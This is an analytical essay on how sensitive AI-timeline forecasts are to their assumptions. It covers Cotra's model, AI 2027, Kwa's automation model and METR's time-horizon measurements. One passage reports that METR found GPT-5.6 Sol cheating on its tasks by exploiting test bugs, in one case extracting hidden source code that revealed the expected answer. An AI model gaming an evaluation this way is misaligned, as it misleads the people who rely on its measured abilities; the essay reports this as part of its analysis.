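These calculations draw each input independently, but the inputs are often correlated. For example, a harder target might mean both a larger gap and slower algorithmic progress. A correlation of −0.5 between gap and growth would raise the spread in the first example from 4.9 years to 6.0, while a correlation of +0.5 would reduce it from 4.9 years to 3.5.

There is a case for either sign, since Cotra expected algorithms to improve more slowly on harder problems and later research found the opposite.

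The components of growth can also move together. If spending, hardware and algorithms each have a standard deviation of 0.115 and vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2. An investment boom could raise all three at once by paying for data centres, chip design and researchers. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the sum would be 0.35. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors all fell on the same side as her large one. A single forecast can't establish a correlation, but drawing the inputs independently may understate the probability of such a run of errors.

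The assumption that years are independent is easier to overlook. A modeller might draw a new growth rate for every year of every run. The fast and slow years then average out, so over 12.5 years growth adds less than one year to the spread instead of 3.1 years. Drawing a new rate each year is reasonable for fluctuations around a known trend, but when the trend is unknown, as it was for algorithmic progress in 2020, each run needs to use the same rate in every year.

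A modeller can handle correlated inputs by first drawing their common cause, such as the level of investment, and then drawing the other inputs from distributions that depend on it. Ordinary Sobol indices do not apply to correlated inputs, because the inputs share some of their variance and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

### Ranges set by one person

A simulation can't produce a date that depends on a value outside the ranges it draws from. Cotra's estimates of the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency were all two years or more, while Hobbhahn's ranged from 1.3 to 1.6 years. Epoch AI's later figure implies a doubling time of less than eight months, which is outside both ranges.

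At that rate, the calculation above gives a 66% chance of a wait of 15 years or less. Spreading the input across all of Cotra's sources raised the chance only from 8% to 16%. A range helps when it contains the true value, but the range from Cotra's sources did not contain it.

There is some evidence that forecasters in this field set their ranges badly. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range questions) predicted scores on AI benchmarks. On tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. These forecasts were for test scores about a year ahead. Ranges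 for growth over several decades are harder to set and take much longer to check.

A partial remedy is to ask several people separately for their distributions and use one person's complete set in each run of the simulation. The result then includes their disagreement and preserves any links each person sees between inputs. This method doesn't help if everyone relied on the same study.

### Inputs near a critical value

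Some models behave in completely different ways on either side of a particular input value. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study an example: a model in which AI has taken over AI research, so that better software amounts to more researchers, who produce better software. If A is the quality of the software, it grows according to

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε)

The exponent ε depends on a ratio r. The numerator of r measures how much progress increases when research labour increases, and the denominator measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If r is greater than 1, ε is positive, each doubling of quality takes less time than the last, and quality becomes infinite in a finite time. This "explosion" is the point where the equation stops being usable, not a physical event. If r is 1 or less, the explosion never happens.

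The wait is inversely proportional to ε, and so to the amount by which r exceeds 1. With Li and colleagues' settings, in which quality initially doubles about every 4.5 months, the wait is about 17 months if r is 1.386, 5.4 years if r is 1.1, and 54 years if r is 1.01. Estimates of r are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases. One published estimate has a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, and the critical value of 1 is well inside it.

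Li and colleagues drew r from a lognormal distribution that matches this interval. The chance that r exceeds 1 is 74.3%. In those cases, the median wait for an explosion is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15.0% chance of exceeding five years and a 7.4% chance of exceeding ten. Across all cases, including those where r is 1 or less, the chance of no explosion within ten years is about 31%.

Li and colleagues prove that, for long waits in general, doubling the length of the wait roughly halves the chance of exceeding it, as the two tail figures show. This chance falls too slowly for the wait to have a finite average. Each doubling of the period considered adds about six months to the average, without limit. Their model also includes random timing in the arrival of new ideas, but that alone doesn't produce such a tail. With r known to be 1.386 and each idea doubling the quality of the software,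 90% of waits fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months, and the chance of a longer wait falls exponentially.

The average date in a Monte Carlo run therefore never converges. It drifts upwards and jumps whenever a draw lands close to 1. The variance is also infinite, so Sobol indices, which divide up the variance, are undefined. The median and the probability of arrival by a given year remain well defined, and a modeller should report those instead. T = G/g would have the same tail if the distribution for growth put appreciable probability on values near zero.

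Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. They checked the calculation but not the interval for r, and they hold r constant although physical limits would eventually push it below 1. They also measure the wait from the point when AI has already taken over the research, not from today.

### The case for independent replication

Several people have put their own values into Cotra's and Davidson's models. But in a review published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has systematically replicated either model, which would mean rebuilding it independently, looking for coding errors and testing the results under other assumptions. They note that this is standard practice in other sciences whose predictions carry high stakes. They also note that large expert communities have developed climate models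 over decades, while single teams or individuals usually produce the influential AI forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues call for independent replication of Cotra's model and others like it, with sensitivity analysis of the key inputs. For Cotra's model, they name these inputs as willingness to spend, the compute requirement and algorithmic progress. They also want competing models with different structures, teams assigned to find the conditions under which a forecast fails, and a shared record of each major model's input values. That record would let an analyst draw inputs from several modellers' estimates instead of only one modeller's.

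Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors then checked and revised it. The review calls the sensitivity of these forecasting models extreme and says that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can move Cotra's dates by decades. The calculations are needed to check claims like this. Even after spending reaches its ceiling, when changing the requirement by an order of magnitude moves the date by about four years, a shift of two decades would take a change of five orders of magnitude.

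## Changing the equations and the data behind them

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs but uses the same equations in every run. The formula T = G/g, for example, assumes that effective compute grows by a constant number of orders of magnitude a year. No value of g can represent growth that keeps speeding up or that levels off before it reaches the requirement. If AI progress does either, every run is wrong. The spread of dates doesn't reveal this error, because it measures only how far the runs differ from one another.

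The form of a model's equations is a structural assumption. A modeller can test it by fitting different equations to the same past data, checking how well each predicts data held back from the fitting, and comparing their forecasts. If the equations fit equally well, the choice between them hardly matters as long as they give similar dates. But if the dates are very different, the forecast depends on the modeller's reasons for preferring one set of equations, and better estimates of the inputs won't change that.

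### Doublings that keep getting faster

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, along with a timeline model that preceded its AI Futures Model. The timeline model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and the first doubling takes about 4.5 months.

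The modellers were unsure what happens after that, so they simulated three possibilities. In 45% of the runs, every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. In another 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. In the remaining 10%, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

If the first doubling takes time t₁ and each later one takes a fraction d of the one before, then

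time for n doublings = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time never exceeds t₁/(1 − d). If t₁ is 4.5 months and d is 0.9, the limit is 45 months. The modelled horizon becomes infinite at that point, so it will have passed any threshold the modeller set. The starting horizon affects only n, the number of doublings needed, and each extra doubling adds less time than the one before. The table gives the time until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of human work.

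| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.0 | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 103 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 48.8 | 219 months | 45 months |

A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the accelerating forecast by 11 months.

Peter Johnson found this behaviour in 2025 by running the modellers' code with different starting points. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the full model's median moved only to 2035, and its most likely date barely changed. Johnson argued that the accelerating runs practically fix the median. The model's 80% range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, so most of these runs hit their limit after 25 to 90 months, regardless of the other inputs. The accelerating runs make up 45% of all runs, so only a few of the others have to finish early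 for the total to reach half, which sets the median.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. The modellers replied more fully in late 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that the speed of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This argument is sound, and it changes the result considerably. An AI with a one-second horizon would first need about ten slower doublings to reach 15 minutes. Under the 10% rule, these would take nearly seven years, which moves the limit from under four years away to more than ten.

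But the published code did not make that adjustment. And for a forecast that starts from the horizon AI has actually reached, the limit still depends only on t₁ and d. The limit comes after 30 months if d is 0.85 and after 90 months if d is 0.95. The original model used 0.9 in every accelerating run, so one of its most influential numbers had no range. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected to this in a long critique in June 2025. An updated model that Lifland had released shortly before already gave d a distribution.

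### Whether the horizon should accelerate

The main argument for acceleration is that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential if developers can use a finite amount of effective compute to build an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. METR's researchers made the same argument in the paper that introduced the measure.

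Lifland also thinks that getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes. Those abilities carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should come more easily.

titotal doubted both. Long tasks have fewer tutorials and worked examples for an AI to learn from, which could make later doublings harder. titotal also found the idea of an infinite horizon implausible. Some of this disagreement is about definitions. The AI Futures Project measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an infinite horizon means only that the AI can do whatever people can do, given any amount of time. Someone who thinks of the horizon as a count of steps, or as difficulty in itself, will expect some tasks always to be out of reach.

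Even if the horizon does become infinite, its growth could stay exponential until it reaches several years and become faster than exponential only after that. A forecast of the superhuman coder might then need only the exponential part. The modellers accept that this is conceivable but expect the faster growth to appear earlier.

Lifland also tried to estimate d without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. He compared how hard it seemed to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years. His answers implied a d of about 0.93 between hours and weeks and about 0.7 between weeks and years. By these estimates, a constant d makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept a constant d because he found no equally simple equation that did better, and set its median at 0.92 for the next model.

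### Running the model backwards

Modellers can test a forecasting equation by running it into the past and comparing the result, called a backcast, with what happened. titotal's backcast exposed an outright mistake in AI 2027.

Besides the horizon trend, the model includes a progress multiplier, which is how much faster AI research goes because researchers use AI. The median inputs put it at 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code interpolated geometrically between these values, so the multiplier halfway was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Extended back to 2022, the same rule gave about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down.

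Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway between those values, the multiplier is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, and further back in time it approaches 1 without falling below it. Wider ranges for the two inputs would not have revealed the error, because the published rule gives a multiplier below 1 at some point in the past whenever the later value is higher than the earlier one. Correcting the error made the median date nine months later.

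The correction also changed which curve better matched METR's past measurements. The exponential backcast had looked decent and the accelerating one poor, but after the correction the accelerating curve fitted better and the exponential did worse on the earliest models. The modellers say the good fit was largely luck. They don't treat backcasts as strong evidence, because there are few data points and METR's series combines three sets of tests with different properties.

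AI 2027's other method included a sensitivity test that was almost certain to find little effect. The method used scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, to forecast when AI would reach 1.5, the modellers' estimate of the best human score. They fitted a curve that levels off at 2.0 and reported that moving this ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that every ceiling in that range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The simulation also did not use the fitted curve, because each forecaster had entered a date by judgement. The modellers replied that the curve had informed those dates, and they made their write-up clearer.

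The modellers revised the time-horizon method in response to criticisms by Johnson and titotal, and made a few small improvements of their own. With Lifland's inputs, these changes moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The modellers call revisions of this size normal in a young field, and they maintain that a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

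They did not dispute titotal's most general point, that very different curves fit the same data. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and saw almost no difference in how well they matched the past. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Thomas Kwa's smaller model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 kept the accelerating form but measured each doubling in effective compute instead of months. It draws d from a distribution, so one equation can cover acceleration (d below 1), exponential growth (d equal to 1) and slowing growth (d above 1). This turns part of a structural assumption into an input, which makes it easier to test. However, no value of d makes the horizon level off at a ceiling.

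Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026, reports that changing d could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The formula for n doublings helps explain this range. If an Automated Coder is 15 doublings away, those doublings together require 6 times as much progress as the first one alone when d is 0.85, 9 times when it is 0.92, 15 times when it is 1 and 22 times when it is 1.05. The spread in years is probably even wider, because the model expects compute to grow more slowly after about 2030, and only the forecasts with a high d extend into that period.

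Kwa doubts that anyone can determine d precisely, because the time horizon is too loosely defined, so he built a model that doesn't use the time horizon. His model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the efficiency of AI software (S) and the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do (f).

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

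L is the number of human researchers and C is physical compute. Kwa supplies projections of both. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest. Each remaining task gets twice as much human effort at f = 0.5 and 100 times as much at f = 0.99. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to progress, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

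C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa varies 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2. To get from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which is 3.0 orders of magnitude when 1/v is 1.5 and 8.4 when it is 4.2. Kwa's model therefore also has a gap between partial and nearly full automation, and the size of that gap is again one of the main unknowns.

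He chose several assumptions that make the date later: the horizon does not accelerate, AI never automates all of the work, and progress on automated tasks can't make up for a lack of progress on the others. His treatment of labour and compute makes it earlier. The median date for 99% automation is 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). This milestone differs from the Automated Coder because it covers research as well as coding.

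Kwa then varied one input at a time, drawing the others from their ranges. Only β and 1/v moved the date much. A β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives 2034. The date falls after 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, meaning that effective compute must grow more than 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The contribution of labour relative to compute hardly affects the date, because both grow fast.

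Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His tests can't support a claim about every reasonable model, because they change the inputs but keep the same equations. He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, so the forecast depends on the curve's shape far beyond anything observed. Suppose automation slows to half its usual pace after 90% because the last tasks are unusually hard to automate. At the middle value of 1/v, the final stretch would then need three more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Kwa also notes that he can't test the model on earlier years, since AI did little of the research before 2025.

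His model's agreement with more complex ones is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took its inputs from other timeline models and from asking around. He wrote the model up in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact year.

Lifland finds the way the model in Kwa's METR note combines labour and compute implausible, because it implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the result much. The AI Futures Project had already told titotal that it prefers simple models when all else is equal, but that with a simpler model it would have to adjust by intuition for whatever the model left out. Its 2026 model gives coding uplift more weight than time horizons, which brings it closer to the kind of direct measure that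 Kwa prefers.

### How firm the time-horizon data are

The time horizon that forecasters extrapolate as data is itself the output of a statistical model. METR gives an AI about 230 tasks, most of them in software, and records which ones it completes. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, timing them where it can and otherwise using an expert's estimate. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the AI's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

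In March 2026, METR tested how much its results depend on choices in this procedure. It had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The test focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was the longest METR had measured at the time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |
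| Another curve relating task length to success | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | About 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Capping every task at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower |

Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks. When METR changed the model's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Very long tasks would correct this, but the suite had none over 30 hours.

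Errors of this size have a modest effect on a forecast date. If the horizon doubles every four months, a measurement that is twice the true value makes an exponential forecast four months too early. Errors that affect some models more than others are a larger problem. METR estimates that errors in task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizon before Claude Opus 4.5 and inflated it after that. Suppose the horizon appears to double three times in a year, but the final measurement is 40% too high. The true doubling time is then 4.8 months instead of four. Errors that grow towards the end of the series can make steady growth look like acceleration.

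METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

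They checked their method by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. On all 12 of their measures, it did better than the best of the METR curves they compared it with. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

This matters for d because, if AI ability rises steadily with effective compute, each doubling of the horizon took less effective compute between two and 30 minutes than at shorter or longer horizons, and a constant d can't reproduce that pattern. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, rescaled to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. But they see no reason why the same relationship should hold for tasks longer than those in the suite, and forecasts of automated coding depend on those longer tasks.

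METR and these two statisticians could compare curves on held-out results because each AI attempts hundreds of tasks. The trend over time has far fewer data points, since each leading model supplies only one.

### A curve that levels off

The clearest alternative to both exponential and accelerating growth is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Growth starts to slow at the inflection point, which is at half the curve's final height. METR had considered this form and rejected it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, explains that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

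Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 36 times as much as a 100% error on a two-minute horizon, so the newest few models determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They aimed to show that a plateau is plausible, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

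Later measurements soon conflicted with the single sigmoid. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released two months after the inflection point, at 2 hours 17 minutes. A sigmoid that reached half its height in June and passes near that point can't rise much above four and a half hours. METR's horizon for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was 12 hours after the March correction. The lowest estimate in METR's March test, made by leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors in task lengths, was still about five hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task suite in the meantime.

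Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers. As one levels off, the other drives growth, so the product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. Progress would then stall unless researchers found something as important as reasoning. This model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about July 2026, so only measurements after that could show which fits better.

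### Measurements after the curves diverge

By then METR's test could hardly measure the best models. In May 2026 METR warned that its test suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours. In June it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated (METR 2026).

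| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

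The scoring rule also changes which growth curve seems to fit. By METR's corrected figure, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and exponential growth from there predicts about 25 hours for late June. A result of 11.3 hours would look like the start of a plateau, while 270 hours would look like acceleration. The standard method's interval is consistent with both a plateau and exponential growth.

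METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against a general plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks that a computer can mark. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

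A different measure also provides new evidence of acceleration. METR examined unpublished data inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, though he notes that the released models alone could be read that way. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

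Even if progress has doubled in speed, that doesn't show that d is below 1. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and timeline models already represent that effect separately, through the progress multiplier or its equivalent. Johnson made this objection to AI 2027 in 2025. Its model included both faster research and doublings that got easier by themselves, and he argued that one observed speed-up could not be used as evidence for both.

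In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to show that the tasks it completes there are much shorter than METR's trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart predicts. Four months is a short period, and real work is messier than METR's tasks. But an Automated Coder would have to do that messier work, so a forecaster also has to decide whether to extrapolate the horizon on METR's tasks or the one on real work.

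When it is unclear which form of equation is right, a modeller can run the forecast under each one and publish each date with its weight. AI 2027's headline median combined runs that were bound to reach an infinite horizon within a few years with runs that were not. If the two dates had been shown side by side, readers could have replaced the 45% weight with their own.

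## Deciding whether a change in the probability means anything

Most of the tests so far measure how many years a forecast date moves. But a foundation considering a ten-year research programme needs to know how likely transformative AI is before the programme ends. To convert a change in the date into a change in that probability, the foundation needs the spread of the forecast as well as its median.

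### From a date to a probability

Suppose a forecast is a normal distribution with median m and standard deviation s. The probability of arrival by year y is

P(y) = Φ((y − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its average. With a median of 2040 and a standard deviation of 8 years, 2036 is half a standard deviation before the median, and Φ(−0.5) is 31%.

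Moving the median to 2038 puts 2036 only a quarter of a standard deviation before it, which raises the probability to 40%. Keeping the median at 2040 and doubling the standard deviation to 16 years also gives Φ(−0.25), or 40%. A modeller might move the median because AI systems had improved faster than expected, and might widen the spread after noticing that the model treated an uncertain growth rate as fixed. A reader can't tell which of these happened from the 2036 figure alone, but can tell from the figures for other years.

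| Arrival by | Median 2040, spread 8 years | Median 2038, spread 8 years | Median 2040, spread 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 7% | 11% | 23% |
| 2032 | 16% | 23% | 31% |
| 2036 | 31% | 40% | 40% |
| 2040 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 2052 | 93% | 96% | 77% |

The two-year shift adds about ten percentage points for 2040 but only four for 2028 and three for 2052. Moving the whole curve one year earlier adds exactly the probability that the old forecast gave to the year after the deadline. In this example, years near the median have about five points each and distant years have far less, so a probability near 50% moves most in percentage points. The four-point rise for 2028 is still larger in relative terms than the rise for 2040. The effect near the median is also larger when the forecast is narrower. With a standard deviation of 4 years, a one-year shift adds ten points there.

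Most published forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will match leading human specialists in nearly all mental work. It peaks in 2028, has its median in 2030, and gives an 80% range from 2027 to some year after 2050. Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival by the peak at 27%, so a small shift in dates changes his probability of arrival by a given year most when that probability is near 27%, rather than near 50% as it would be with a symmetrical curve.

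A modeller can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of changes to the model by running the old model on the new data, then the new model on the old data, and comparing each result with the original forecast. The first difference comes from the evidence and the second from the model. The two effects may not add up to the total change, as with Crox's two changes to Davidson's model.

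### Three ways to estimate the error

A change of nine percentage points matters if the model's error is two points, but means little if the error is 20. Nobody can measure that error before transformative AI arrives, but there are three rough substitutes.

To judge a change in the probability, the modeller runs each version of the model that an informed critic could defend and records the range of probabilities for a fixed year. If the medians run from 2036 to 2046 and the standard deviation stays at 8 years, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 11% to 50%. A move from 31% to 40% is well inside that range.

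Real models vary at least this much. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth in the time horizon with exponential growth and kept his other inputs. This delayed his forecast date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent models gave 2030.

Some forecasters allow for this error using their own judgement. In August 2026, a model used by Brendan Halstead, another modeller at the AI Futures Project, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His correction for what the model might be missing is about as large as the whole shift in the worked example.

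**The spread across models of the same milestone** can expose a mistake that every version of one model shares. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Forethought shows that their medians differed greatly but their distributions overlapped a lot. Ord thinks a mixture of the three is a reasonable forecast for a reader to use. He also notes that in a set of leading forecasts Epoch AI collected in 2023, every distribution had at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% dates. For a normal distribution, a 50-year gap implies a standard deviation of about 20 years, so moving the median by one year changes the probability for any given date by at most two percentage points.

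Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, so he was less likely to have chosen them to agree. But one team had chosen all the inputs, and the three methods used the same model for much of the calculation. The modellers acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

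A change in the probability can be compared with the size of the modeller's own past revisions, which also reflect mistakes that nobody had thought to include in an uncertainty range. If a forecaster's probability for a fixed year usually moves by 15 points between updates, a new change of nine points is ordinary. A large revision doesn't by itself mean that the earlier model was bad, because a forecaster who has learned a lot should change the forecast substantially. The part of a revision that comes from fixing the model is a better guide to the model's error than the whole revision.

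Probabilities also sometimes change without new evidence or a fix to the model. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster said his views fell between those of two AI Futures modellers, then checked his own numbers and withdrew the comparison. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### The record of revisions

The table lists five revisions to medians or central estimates. "Superhuman AI Researcher", in the last row, is the AI Futures Project's name for an AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete.

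| Revision | Milestone | Before | After | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | 2040 | Changes to the model and the bar for the milestone |
| AI Futures Project, April to December 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | Model repair |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 to April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New evidence, by the modellers' account |
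| AI Futures Project, April to August 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Slightly earlier | New methods, with little net effect |
| Lifland, August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | New evidence |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from about 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds. A normal distribution that gives 15% by 2036 and a median of 2050 has a standard deviation of 13.5 years. Moving the median to 2040 and keeping the standard deviation the same gives 38% by 2036, so the earlier median is enough to explain the whole rise.

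She listed her reasons in rough order of importance, and the main ones were changes to her assumptions rather than new observations. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the more capable AI she had first imagined. If the field needs ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that speed up the work tenfold would cut that to one year. This lower threshold also made short training horizons more plausible, since such a system wouldn't need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. She also gave more weight to networks that need about as much computation as a scaled-up language model, and she wanted growth rates to depend on investment and on how much AI helps with research.

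She ranked new evidence lower on her list of reasons. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given scaling an 80% chance of being enough, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as her report had assumed, but this corrected an old figure rather than showing progress since then. She didn't say how many of the 20 points came from each cause, but her ranking suggests that most came from reconsidering the model.

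Her figures were also less exact than they looked. She said that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. In 2022 she forecast a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Readers thought the slower rise between 2026 and 2030 made little sense, and one suggested moving the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028.

### Repairs and evidence at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published a breakdown of its December 2025 revision, and few other forecasters have published anything comparable. The project compared a run of its old model with a run of its new one, both with Lifland's inputs set to their medians, and found a difference of about five years.

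- About two years came from a smaller speed-up of research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and it contained the interpolation error that titotal found.
- Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year.
- Treating the computing power for experiments as a separate input added another.
- New estimates of other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because the time horizon at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected.

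Only 0.6 years of the change, about an eighth of the total, clearly comes from new evidence. Some of the lower projections for computing power may also reflect new evidence. The modellers say that changes in their modelling moved their views more than the evidence did.

A repair of this kind should change the mind of someone who relied on the faulty model much more than that of someone who never trusted it. Lifland had only partly trusted his. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* followed its two methods with an overall forecast that allowed for other factors, and his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's, because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. In December 2025 he put the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, in mid-2032.

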